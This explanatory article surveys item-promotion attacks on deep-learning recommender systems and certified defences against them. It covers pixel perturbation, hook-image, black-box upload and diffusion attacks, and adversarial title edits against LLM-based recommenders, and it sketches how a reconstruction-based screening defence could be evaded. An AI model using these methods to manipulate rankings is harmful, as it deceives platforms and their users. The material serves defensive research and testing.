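# Item promotion attacks on deep-learning recommender systems, and what certified defences guarantee

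## What a recommender computes and what an attacker can change

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as products, videos, posts or songs, from a large catalogue for each user and ranks them. Few people scroll far, so an item's rank largely decides how many people see it, and whoever sells or uploads the item has a reason to push it higher than it merits. Researchers call doing so item promotion, or a push attack. *Robust Recommender System*, a 2023 survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, cites 2018 newspaper reports of a trade in fake YouTube views as one example of the false data that recommenders take in.

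How far an attacker can raise an item in the ranking depends on how the system ranks items. A deep-learning recommender represents the user and each item as vectors of numbers, called embeddings. It computes a score for each item from the user's vector and the item's vector, then sorts the items by score.

### From identifiers, clicks and pictures to a score

The simplest vector starts from an identifier. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) represents each user as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per user, with a 1 in that user's position and zeros everywhere else. *Simultaneous Learning of the Inputs and Parameters in Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2022) writes the next step as a matrix product, in which multiplying the one-hot vector for user j by a table with one row per user gives row j. In effect the model looks up a row, and training sets the numbers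 in it. Items get their own table. "A small change to the input" has no obvious meaning here, because user 4,071 is not a slightly altered user 4,072, and swapping one for the other swaps the whole row.

A user's history can enter the same way, with a 1 for every item the user has clicked, which makes the input multi-hot. In the base model of *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017), the lookup returns one vector per clicked item, and the model sums or averages these vectors because its later layers need an input of fixed length. With averaging, if k clicked items have the mean vector m, adding an item with vector e moves the mean by (e − m)/(k + 1). One planted click therefore makes up a fifth of the average for a user with four earlier clicks and a hundredth for a user with 99. Many newer systems process the history in order with a transformer, the kind of neural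 network also used in chatbots, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them.

Neither lookup helps with an item that arrived a minute ago. Nobody has clicked it, so training has never adjusted its row. The model has to compute a vector for such a cold item from its content. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, a study of short-video ranking, feed the cover, the title and the frames to ready-made image-and-text encoders, and a smaller trained network maps the result to the item's vector. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, a study of doctored product images, test among others a recommender called VBPR, which adds a visual term to the click-based ones:

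s(u, i) = α + β(u) + β(i) + γ(u) · γ(i) + θ(u) · EΦ(x)

Here α, β(u) and β(i) are constants for the system, the user and the item, γ(u) and γ(i) are vectors learned from clicks, x is the item's picture, Φ is an image encoder, E is a matrix that shrinks the encoder's output, and θ(u) describes the user's visual taste. For a cold item, β(i) and γ(i) contain nothing learned from clicks, so only the last term meaningfully distinguishes one cold item from another, and that term depends on a picture the seller chose.

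The distinction between identifier and content is also becoming less clear. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) describes how YouTube replaced video IDs with codes derived from the videos' content. In principle, this gives an uploader some influence over the identifier too.

Once the model has two vectors, the simplest score is their inner product, which is found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Xiangnan He and colleagues argued that a fixed formula in a few dimensions cannot reproduce every pattern of similarity between users, so they replaced it with a neural network that takes both vectors and learns the scoring rule from data. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) repeated the comparison and found that a carefully configured inner product largely outperforms the network. The inner product also takes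 far less computation to use at scale, since fast algorithms exist for finding the items that score highest.

### Learning from pairs

Most training data consists of clicks, views and purchases, which record only what people chose. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. In *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) pointed out that a model trained to output 1 for clicked items and 0 for all others cannot rank at all if it fits its data perfectly, because it has learned to score 0 for every item it must rank in future.

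Their remedy was to train on triples (u, i, j): a user, an item that the user clicked, and an item that the user did not. The loss for one triple is

−ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and a further term penalizes large parameters. With equal scores the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the clicked item leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training draws triples at random and, after each one, adjusts the vectors to widen the clicked item's lead. Pairs that already stand far apart in the right order cause hardly any adjustment.

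The loss contains only differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of a user's scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to that user's other scores. Faking a click is worthwhile because one click can produce many triples. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, an account whose only click is on item i supplies 9,999 possible triples, all with i as the preferred item.

### Ranking in stages

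Running a large network on every item at every visit would take too long, so platforms filter first. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described one model that generates candidates and another that ranks them, and already called this two-stage split classic. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a longer cascade. Retrieval takes thousands of candidates from a billion-scale catalogue, a lightweight pre-ranking step cuts them to hundreds, and a final step with richer features orders them, all within a few hundred milliseconds.

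The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, which uses both kinds of scoring. To find posts from accounts a user does not follow, the system compares a user vector with post vectors by inner product. A transformer then predicts the probability of each of 15 actions for each candidate, including likes, replies, blocks and reports. The system scores each post by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. It then adjusts the scores, for instance to avoid showing too many posts by one author, and sorts the posts by score.

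A promoted item has to pass every stage, so a result from one stage does not establish that an attack would work on the whole system. Liu and Larson add each cold item to about 1,000 candidates that a first-stage model has picked for the user, and record where the second stage ranks it. This mimics a platform that reserves some places for new items. A high rank is hard to reach because the other candidates all suit the user, but the test does not measure whether the item would have passed first-stage retrieval by itself.

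### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows

A seller or uploader can edit an item's image, title and description and, for a video, its cover and hashtags. Zhang and colleagues classify such edits separately from fake accounts, which click or rate as their owner directs. A real user's history is harder to reach, but not entirely safe. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang and Gong describe an earlier attack in which a web page made a visitor's browser send requests to another site, planting visits in that person's history. They add that the attack was hard to carry out on a large scale.

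Attackers' knowledge varies as much as their control. Yang and Gong study recommenders built on which items people visit together. Their best-informed attacker has the full record of joint visits, a weaker one sees the public recommendation lists and the view counts, and the weakest sees only the lists. For image attacks, Liu and Larson consider an insider who has the users' embeddings, an attacker who has only the image encoder, which is often a public model, and one who knows only the name of a product that sells well. X's release includes a small trained version of its ranking model, so an outsider can now practise attacks on it, though it is unclear how closely it matches the model in production.

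An attacker who knows everything can still search badly, so the insider is not always the upper bound on damage that both studies take it to be. On data from Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site, Liu and Larson's insider attack on VBPR lowered the average score of the promoted items by 0.79, while the attack that used only the encoder and a popular product's picture raised it by 1.60.

Evasion attacks change the input to a model that the platform has already trained, while poisoning attacks change the data on which the platform trains it. Poisoning usually relies on fake accounts, but it can also use item content. *VENOMREC* (2026), for example, poisons recommenders built on large language models through several item modalities at once. A doctored photo can be an evasion attack when the seller uploads it and a poisoning attack once the platform retrains on a catalogue that contains it.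 One particular difficulty in defending against evasion, which Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) stress in *Band Together*, is that nobody knows during training which item an attacker will later pick, so every item is a potential target.

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote a rival's item or spoil the recommendations in general, and a defence against general damage may do little against promotion. RandomAttack, one of the comparison attacks in *VENOMREC*'s clothing experiments, raised the exposure rate of the promoted items from zero to 0.133. The recommender's ordinary hit rate in the top 20 fell only from 0.342 to 0.336, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

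### Perturbed embeddings as a modelling device

Many studies alter the embedding directly instead of the photo or title. Xian and colleagues add one vector to the image embedding and another to the text embedding, each no longer than a fixed limit ε, because this allows finer and more efficient manipulation than editing raw inputs. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) notes that recommenders trained with BPR on identifiers alone are vulnerable to perturbations of the model's parameters, which in such models are the embeddings.

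No ordinary seller can do either of these things. A seller uploads a file and the encoder computes the vector, which only someone with write access to the platform's systems could set directly. The perturbed embedding is best read as a model of the attack, and it can allow too much or too little. A ball of radius ε around an embedding contains vectors that no real picture or title would produce, so a defence may lose accuracy by guarding against attacks that cannot occur. The ball can also be too small. Wang and colleagues found that real edits to covers and titles moved the features much farther than the perturbation sizes at which adversarial training still preserved recommendation quality. A result about embeddings can support a claim about photos or titles only once someone has established how far an edit to the photo or title can move the embedding.

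### Measuring promotion

Prediction shift is the change in an item's score after the attack, averaged over users. It is simple to compute, but it can't be compared between models whose scores lie on different scales. A higher score also does not help the attacker unless it passes a competing item's score.

HR@N, the hit rate, is the share of users who have the item in their top N. It measures what an attacker wants more directly, and a small increase can affect many users. On the Amazon men's clothing data that Liu and Larson use, which has 34,244 users, a rise of 0.01 in HR@5 puts an item into the top five of about 340 more users.

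Wang and colleagues' main measure is rank-percentile gain. It is the item's rank before the edit minus its rank after, expressed as a percentage of the catalogue and averaged over an audience. In their catalogue of 19,738 videos, one point is about 197 places. The measure counts movement anywhere in the list, so an item that climbs from the 90th percentile to the 60th gains 30 points even though users still don't see it. It is therefore best reported with a hit rate.

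A toy catalogue of four items shows how the measures can give different results. Ana has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and Ben has (0, 1). An item's score for a user is the inner product of their vectors, and the attacker is promoting item C.

| Item | Vector | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.840 (1st) | 0.60 (3rd) |
| B | (0.40, 0.86) | 0.836 (2nd) | 0.86 (2nd) |
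| C | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.800 (3rd) | 0.40 (4th) |
| D | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.620 (4th) | 0.90 (1st) |
| C after edit 1 | (0.74, 0.43) | 0.850 (1st) | 0.43 (4th) |
| C after edit 2 | (0.70, 0.45) | 0.830 (3rd) | 0.45 (4th) |

Edit 1 adds (0.04, 0.03) to C's vector, a change of length 0.05, or about 6% of the vector's length. The change points in Ana's direction and moves C from third place to first in her list. It also raises Ben's score for C from 0.40 to 0.43, but C stays last in his list. Edit 2 has the same length but points in Ben's direction, and it raises both of C's scores without changing either rank.

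Both edits produce a prediction shift of 0.04, so measuring only prediction shift would make them look equally harmful. Edit 1 raises HR@1 from 0 to 0.5, and its rank-percentile gain is 50 points for Ana and 0 for Ben, an average of 25. Under edit 2, HR@1 stays at 0 and the rank-percentile gain is 0. HR@3 is 0.5 throughout.

### What a certificate is

If a tester tries a hundred edits on item C and none of them promotes it, that is evidence of empirical robustness, meaning resistance to the attacks that someone has tried. An untried edit may still work. A certificate is a proof about all edits within a stated limit, and it has four parts.

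The perturbation set is all the altered inputs that the attacker is assumed able to produce. In the toy catalogue, suppose the attacker can make any change of length at most 0.03 to C's vector. The protected quantity here is C's rank for each user, and the bound is the most that any input in the set can change that rank. Ana's and Ben's vectors both have length 1, so a change to C's vector can raise its inner product with either of them by no more than the length of the change. C's score can therefore reach at most 0.83 for Ana, below B's 0.836, and at most 0.43 for Ben, below A's 0.60, so the certified bound is zero places gained.

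The last part is the confidence, the probability that the stated bound is correct. Here it is 100%, because the bound follows from an inequality. Some methods estimate their bound by sampling, so their certificates state a small chance that the bound is wrong, which is different from the chance that an attack succeeds. One such method is randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of its input and certifies the majority answer.

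A bound is sound if no attack in the set exceeds it, and tight if some attack comes close to it. The limit of 0.03 on the rise in Ana's score is both, because an edit pointing straight in her direction raises the score by exactly 0.03. We could get a looser bound by treating each coordinate of C separately. Neither can grow by more than 0.03, so Ana's score can rise by at most 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.042. This bound is also sound, but it would allow C a score of 0.842, ahead of A, so it could not rule out first place even though C never leaves third.

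The same gap appears in real systems. For one version of their ranker, Wang and colleagues prove that no edit to a new video's cover, title or hashtags can gain more than 7.5 rank-percentile points on average, provided the video itself stays the same. Their strongest attack gained 5.4. Since a successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case and a sound certificate gives an upper bound, the true worst case lies between 5.4 and 7.5 points. For another design, they could certify only a bound of 46 to 50 points, while the attack gained 13 to 15. That certificate is also valid, but a platform learns little from it about its actual exposure.

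What a guarantee protects matters as much as its numerical bound. Zhang and colleagues define a recommender as robust if its performance on test data changes by no more than a fixed amount, whatever change of limited size an attacker makes to the training data. This definition has the form of a certificate because it covers every change within that limit. But it protects performance over the whole test set, which can barely change even when a single item climbs into thousands of recommendation lists.

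## Testing item images

An image attack exploits a cold item's dependence on its picture. The attacker searches for pixel changes that move the encoder's output, and with it the item's vector, towards what many users like. The changed picture should still look like the same product to a shopper.

### How small pixel changes add up

An image encoder is a chain of differentiable functions. Anyone with a copy can therefore compute how strongly each pixel value affects any number calculated from the output, and the list of these effects is called the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

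x* = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the picture, L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 32 lets each value change by about an eighth of the range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, and after each one it brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit.

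These changes are effective because they all push L the same way. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose L is a weighted sum of them and every weight has the same magnitude a. An FGSM step then raises L by 150,528 × εa. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it typically shifts L by about √150,528 × εa, which is 388 times less. Real encoders are only roughly linear, and only over small changes, but the gap is large enough that adding random noise to pictures reveals little about how vulnerable a platform is to attack.

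The first attacks of this kind on recommenders worked by fooling an image classifier. In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) altered pictures from a rarely recommended category, such as socks, until the classifier labelled them as a frequently recommended one, such as running shoes. They used FGSM and PGD against VBPR and AMR, a relative of VBPR trained on perturbed image features. The attacks changed the recommendation lists, but people still recognized the original product in the altered pictures.

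This route is indirect, because the ranker uses the encoder's features and not the class label. Altering a sock's image until it is classified as a running shoe may move its features in a direction that few users care about. The method also has no target class for an item that already belongs to the popular class, such as a running shoe, as Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*.

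### Aiming at the ranking itself

In 2021 Liu and Larson dropped the classifier and attacked the score, with a separate attack for each of their three levels of knowledge.

Against VBPR, the insider, who has every user's vector, looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

Σ θ(u) · EΦ(x + δ), summed over all users u,

with no pixel value changing by more than ε. An inner product is linear, so this equals (Σ θ(u)) · EΦ(x + δ). The insider therefore needs only the sum of the user vectors, and the attack pushes the picture towards the average user's taste.

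The second ranker they attacked, DVBPR, trains its image encoder together with the rest of the model and scores an item by θ(u) · Φ(x) alone. The insider maximizes Σ exp(θ(u) · Φ(x + δ)). The gradient of this sum weights each user by the exponential of their current score, so the search concentrates on users who are already fairly close to seeing the item. For example, a user with a score of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a user with a score of 1.

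The third ranker, AlexRank, ranks items without user vectors. It averages the squared distances between the features of an item's picture and those of each picture in the user's history, and puts items with the smallest averages first. If the features of a user's past pictures have mean m and an average squared distance V from that mean, the average for a picture with features f is ‖f − m‖² + V. The insider does best by pushing f towards the centre of all the users' means.

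The expert attack uses the encoder and a "hook", a product that sells well. It minimizes ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_hook)‖, the distance between the features of the perturbed item image and those of the hook's image. At best, the item gets the same visual vector as the hook, and therefore the same visual score for every user. Both attacks finish by rounding the result to 8-bit values, because any detail finer than that would be lost when the seller saved the file.

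The semantic attack requires no encoder or programming, because the seller only has to include a popular item in the product's picture. Liu and Larson tested a crude version, in which they shrank a picture of popular jeans, pasted it beside the shoes being sold and added a caption saying that the two match. A photograph of a model wearing both would look more natural. They made an example of this but did not test it at scale, because each picture takes manual work.

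### What the three attacks achieved

The experiments used the Amazon men's clothing data, with 110,636 items, and Tradesy, with 33,864 users and 326,393 items. Liu and Larson held out 1,000 cold items from each dataset. For each user, the visual ranker sorted 1,002 items: 1,000 first-stage candidates, one item the user had actually chosen, and one cold item with either its original or its altered picture. The perturbation limit was ε = 32. The hooks were the items with the most interactions, Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy.

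The table gives the average HR@5 of the cold items.

| Data and ranker | Original picture | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.0011 | 0.8296 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.0017 | 0.2678 | 0.0150 | 0.0027 |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.0010 | 0.7211 | 0.0646 | 0.0181 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.0003 | 0.9399 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.0022 | 0.0783 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
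| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.0011 | 0.2711 | 0.0384 | 0.0005 |

For DVBPR on Amazon, a cold item with its original picture appeared in the top five for about 34 of the 34,244 users. The insider attack raised this to about 24,700 users, the expert attack to about 2,200 and the semantic attack to about 620. Ranking the 1,002 items at random would put a given item in the top five with probability 0.005, or for about 170 users, so the unaltered items did worse than chance.

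A better comparison is with the items users had actually chosen, which had an HR@5 of 0.0195 on DVBPR. Pasting in a picture of jeans therefore gave a product with no sales history almost the same chance of a top-five place as an item the user had chosen, and the expert attack gave it more than three times that chance. The chosen items' hit rate barely changed, falling to 0.0192 under the expert attack and 0.0194 under the semantic one.

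The formula above probably explains why AlexRank's results under the insider attack look extreme. Real product pictures are scattered around the centre of the feature space. A picture pushed towards the centre is moderately close to every user's past purchases, which can be enough to rank its item above candidates that are close to some of a user's purchases and far from others.

On Tradesy the hook often failed. Under AlexRank both hook-based attacks lowered the hit rate, and under DVBPR the semantic attack roughly halved it. Liu and Larson attribute this partly to the coat, which had a rather low HR@5 despite being the most popular item. Popularity can come from price, brand or time on the site, none of which an attacker gains by copying the picture. A tester who sees no promotion from one hook has learned only about that hook. It makes more sense to try several hooks that the ranker places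 high for many users.

On Tradesy, the insider attack on VBPR lowered the item's average score but still had a much higher hit rate than the expert attack, 0.0783 against 0.0048. It evidently lowered the score for many users who would never have seen the item anyway and raised it for users to whom the item was already close to being recommended.

Liu and Larson also reran the older classifier attack, with T-shirts as the target class on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. HR@5 rose in five of the 12 combinations of ranker, data set and search method, and fell in the other seven. The largest rise, 0.0183 for VBPR on Tradesy, was about seven times the expert attack's gain on the same system. The classifier attack is erratic, but including it in a test takes little effort.

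### Perturbation size and vector length

At ε = 32 some of the pictures had visible artefacts, so the attack's effect at smaller values of ε also matters. On a subset of 100 cold items from Amazon, the insider attack on VBPR reached an HR@5 of 0.29 at ε = 4 and 0.36 at ε = 32. For AlexRank the figures were 0.79 and 0.83. For DVBPR, HR@5 rose from 0.005 at ε = 4 to 0.04 at 8, 0.37 at 16 and 0.70 at 32. Testing several values of ε is more informative than testing a single small one, which would have made DVBPR look nearly safe.

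Shorter vectors may also make a system more vulnerable. Liu and Larson found signs of this when they trained VBPR with vectors of 20, 50 and 100 numbers, and DVBPR with vectors of 10, 30, 50 and 100. One plausible reason is that when vectors are short, many users' vectors point in similar directions, so a single change to a picture suits more users. A platform that shortens its vectors to save storage should repeat its attack tests afterwards.

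They also suggest stopping sellers from changing an item's picture once people have begun to interact with it. This simple restriction would protect established items but not new ones, and on a second-hand site, where most listings are unique, nearly every item is new.

### Finding the direction by trial uploads

An outsider has no user vectors, and the hook may be badly chosen. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get the direction from the recommender's output. The attacker knows which public image encoder the platform uses, controls an account on the site, and can repeatedly replace the item's picture while watching the item's score or rank in that account's list.

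The attack splits the gradient in two:

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

where p stands for the pixels, f for the encoder's 2,048 features and s for the score. The attacker can compute the second factor on a private copy of the encoder. To estimate the first, the attacker uploads a batch of slightly altered pictures and notes how much each one changes the features and the score. Each upload gives one linear equation, Δf · g = Δs, in the unknown gradient g.

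Determining g completely would take 2,048 uploads. With fewer, many solutions fit, and the attacker takes the shortest one. Batches of 16 to 64 uploads worked, but the attack failed with all 2,048 because the estimate fitted that particular batch too closely. After each batch, the attacker moves every pixel value by at most 1 and starts again. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 steps because beyond that they could see noise on the white backgrounds common in product photos.

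Many sites show the order of items but not their scores. The altered versions of one picture differ little in score, so Cohen and colleagues treated scores as evenly spaced and gave an item at rank r in a catalogue of N the score 1 − r/N. For VBPR on Amazon clothing, with 32 uploads in each of 20 steps, using ranks instead of scores lowered the attack's HR@20 only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53. An attacker with full access to the model reached 0.91, and one who saw only the top 1% of the ranking reached 0.23.

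These figures can't be compared with Liu and Larson's, because this attack tunes each image to a single user and assumes that the attacker has copied that user's entire history into a mock account. Chen and colleagues object that a seller rarely has such information.

A second version of the attack avoids that assumption by using 200 mock accounts, each with one random item in its history. It orders the accounts by how highly the item already ranks for each, and at each step works on the account a quarter of the way down. Working through the accounts in turn failed because a change that helped with one account hurt with many others. With only the top 1% of the ranking visible, the ordered version put the item in the top 20 for around 1.6% of users, or about 2,000 of the site's 127,055. As with the exponential in the insider attack on DVBPR, it helps to concentrate on users whose top recommendations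 the item can realistically enter.

A platform can't assume that its pictures are harmless because they contribute little to accuracy. Adding pictures improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing, yet the attack that saw only ranks still reached an HR@20 of 0.27 for electronics. When Cohen and colleagues replaced an item's picture with that of the most popular item in its category, the item climbed thousands of places on average, but its hit rate stayed near zero. An exact copy is the most that the expert attack can achieve with a given hook, and here the item had to compete with a whole catalogue of 455,412 items instead of a shortlist.

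The weak point of the black-box attack is that it needs many uploads. The settings above required 640 picture changes for one item, and the successful setting with the fewest changes required about 240. A platform could easily notice or cap so many changes, although a seller might spread the trials over several duplicate listings.

### Making the altered picture look natural

Liu and Larson argued that visible artefacts hardly matter, because large platforms can't inspect every picture. Chen and colleagues thought attacks that visibly distort images were unrealistic, because shoppers would notice. Their own attack, IPDGI, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to make pictures by removing noise step by step.

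IPDGI begins by choosing a better hook. It sorts the catalogue's pictures into clusters by their features and takes the most popular item in the target's own cluster, so that a shoe imitates a popular shoe and needs only a small push. It then computes a perturbation ε that brings the two sets of features together, much as in the expert attack. Instead of adding ε to the finished picture, it mixes ε into the random noise δ with which the diffusion process begins:

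x_t = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · (ε + δ)

Here x₀ is the original picture and ᾱ sets how much of it remains at step t. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures, so it removes what looks like noise, and another term steers each step back towards x₀. The perturbation's effect on the features is supposed to remain after this denoising.

The attacker must know the image encoder, as in the expert attack, and have some idea of which items are popular, which they can largely learn from the shop's own pages. Chen and colleagues tested their attack against VBPR, DVBPR and AMR on Amazon's beauty and baby products, and reported stronger promotion and better-looking pictures than with the 2021 attacks. *SC-DAG* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) refined the approach by changing only meaningful regions of the picture and choosing the hook for both popularity and resemblance.

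*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that the attacker knows the encoder. The attacker instead has the histories of a tenth of the users and pictures of the items in those histories. The attacker uses this data to train separate user vectors, which a small network turns into a perturbation inside a diffusion model. Training rewards pictures that stay close to the original in content and structure and whose features, extracted by an off-the-shelf encoder, match the users' tastes.

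For VBPR on the Amazon men's clothing data, AUV-Fusion reached an HR@5 of 0.0205, or about 700 users. The 2021 insider attack reached 0.0012 in the same comparison, compared with 0.2678 in its original experiments. The targets and training settings differ, but most of this drop probably comes from the loss of inside knowledge. A perturbation precisely fitted to one model's vectors has little effect on another model. The large insider figures are best read as a measure of the harm that a leak of the user vectors would cause.

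It is unclear how much AUV-Fusion promotes its target items, because its comparison gives no hit rate for them before the attack. Against DVBPR on Amazon, its HR@5 was 0.0011, or 37 users. That is the best of the four attacks compared, but about the same as Liu and Larson measured for cold items with unaltered pictures. Ling and colleagues chose different targets, the ten items with the fewest interactions. The VBPR result has the same problem. When the picture passed through the diffusion model without the perturbation, HR@5 was still 0.0082, or 40% of its value with the perturbation. Either redrawing the picture promotes the item by itself, or these ten items ranked fairly well to begin with. To distinguish these explanations, a test of a diffusion attack should include both the original picture and a redrawn picture without any perturbation.

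### Cleaning and screening uploads

The easiest defence is to degrade every picture slightly, in the hope of destroying the perturbation while keeping the product recognisable. Liu and Larson tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the altered item's HR@5 down to that of an ordinary cold item. Neither method did this consistently at mild settings, and the insider attack was harder to remove than the expert attack. The strongest settings probably left little or no information about the product in the pictures. This kind of defence may work better for video, where re-encoding has defeated pixel attacks.

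Rounding helps so little because it doesn't reduce the average size of the perturbation. Three bits allow eight levels, spaced about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 32 moves a value to a different level about 88% of the time, and the rounded value then changes by the full 36. The average shift is still about 32.

In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the clean picture from an altered one. A second network compares each upload with its reconstruction and flags the upload if the two differ by more than a threshold. The defence would be easy to install because the recommender stays unchanged.

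The first test of the defence used attacks meant to spoil recommendations in general. On Amazon men's clothing, without an attack, an item the user had really chosen ranked in the top 10 of a list of 101 for 43% of users. The FGSM attack cut this to 3%, and reconstructing the pictures restored it to 41%. The PGD attack cut it to zero, and reconstruction alone raised it only to 9%. Randomly resizing and padding the reconstructed pictures raised it further, to 27%. The defence barely worsened recommendations when the pictures were clean.

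The results against promotion look even better. At ε = 32, reconstruction reduced the prediction shift from 7.13 to 0.32 for the insider attack and from 8.03 to 0.30 for the expert attack. But Yin and colleagues give no hit rates for these attacks, so it is unknown how many users would still have seen the promoted items.

The detector classified 88% to 97% of pictures correctly, depending on the data set and the size of the perturbation. About half of the test pictures were adversarial, a far higher share than a platform would face. Suppose that one upload in 1,000 is adversarial and that the detector misclassifies 5.4% of both altered and unaltered pictures, in line with its accuracy on the men's clothing at ε = 16. Among 100,000 uploads, it would catch about 95 of the 100 altered pictures but also flag almost 5,400 unaltered ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. It could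 still help a platform decide which uploads to inspect first, but the platform could hardly block sellers based on its alarms alone.

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to get past the defence. Liu and Larson had already warned that an attacker who knows how a screening system works can build a new objective to evade it. Here, the attack would need only a small change. The reconstruction network is differentiable, so an attacker with a copy could compute gradients through it and optimize the reconstructed image. Averaging over many random resizings would probably overcome the random step too. Until someone runs such an attack, the reported figures apply only to sellers who don't know about the defence.

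Yin and colleagues also did not test their defence against diffusion attacks. They trained their network on pictures altered by FGSM and PGD, and it removes the kind of noise that those methods leave behind. IPDGI's perturbations are what remains after a denoising process, so there is little reason to expect a second denoiser to remove them. The semantic attack was not tested either, and no such filter can stop it, because the jeans beside the shoes are a real part of the picture and a faithful reconstruction would preserve them.

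## Testing titles, text and video covers

A pixel attack works because thousands of tiny changes add up. Text can't be changed that gradually, because a seller has to replace a whole word or add a whole hashtag. An attacker can gradually resize or move a sticker on a video's cover, but has to choose the sticker itself from separate options. Attackers therefore search among whole edits. These edits are also harder for a platform to remove than pixel noise, because they look like ordinary content.

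### Using a gradient to rank words

A language model looks up each token (a word or part of one) in a table of vectors, much as a recommender looks up a user. A gradient step shifts the token's vector, but the shifted vector matches no row of the table, so nobody can type it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, describes work that rounded shifted vectors to the nearest meaningful word vectors. Rounding can easily undo the attack, because the nearest vector after a short step is usually still that of the original word, and the nearest word after a long step may lie in a different direction.

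*HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by changing single characters, uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to try. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the same estimate to whole tokens. If g is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the vector at one position, replacing token v with token w changes the objective by about

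(e_w − e_v) · g

where e_v and e_w are the two tokens' vectors. Suppose that e_v = (0.1, 0.3) and g = (0.5, −0.2). A candidate with the vector (0.7, 0.1) has an estimated gain of 0.34, so it is worth trying. One with the vector (0.2, 0.9) has an estimated gain of −0.07, so the attacker can skip it.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the estimate takes one backward pass through the model instead of a forward pass for every possible swap. For a title of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing every swap would take about 300,000 forward passes. But the estimate is a linear approximation around the current token, and the replacement may be too far away for it to be accurate, so a tester should run the model on the best few candidates before trusting the ranking. The method also requires the model's weights, which the platform has and a seller normally doesn't.

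### Querying and keeping what works

A seller without access to the model's weights can try edits and keep the ones that help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied four such searches to product titles in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*. Each search has a goal (here, a higher score for the item across many users), a way of generating edits, constraints that reject edits which change too much, and a rule for choosing what to try next. DeepWordBug introduces typos, PuncAttack inserts punctuation, TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and BertAttack replaces words with others that fit the context.

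The table gives results for RecFormer, a recommender that represents a user by the titles of the items in their history. Exposure is the share of users who have the target item in their top 50 recommendations. The targets were a random tenth of each Amazon catalogue.

| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added at random | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
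| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 to be more attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Typos chosen by search (DeepWordBug) | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| Synonyms chosen by search (TextFooler) | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

Praise alone did not increase an item's exposure, and an attractive rewrite increased it only a little. The two searches multiplied it by 3.6 to 6.2, using 33 to 104 queries per item on average. Their edits were not always subtle, since TextFooler changed three or four words per title and only 51% to 64% of the wording still overlapped with the original.

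Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 correct the altered titles. On Sports, this cut the exposure from DeepWordBug's typos to 0.35%, but TextFooler's synonyms still achieved 1.51%, since they are ordinary, correctly spelled words that leave little to correct. Altered titles worked on a second recommender only if it used the same underlying language model. The searches relied on the model's numerical output, and Zhang and colleagues concede that querying a large commercial system so often would be difficult.

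### REAP: searching through a simulated upload

Wang and colleagues apply query-based search to short video in an attack called REAP, which uses only edits that a creator can make. The creator may change the cover, title and hashtags of one new upload, but not the video itself, and has no fake accounts. The aim is to promote the video to an audience with unrelated interests, for example by showing a cooking video to people who watch gaming videos.

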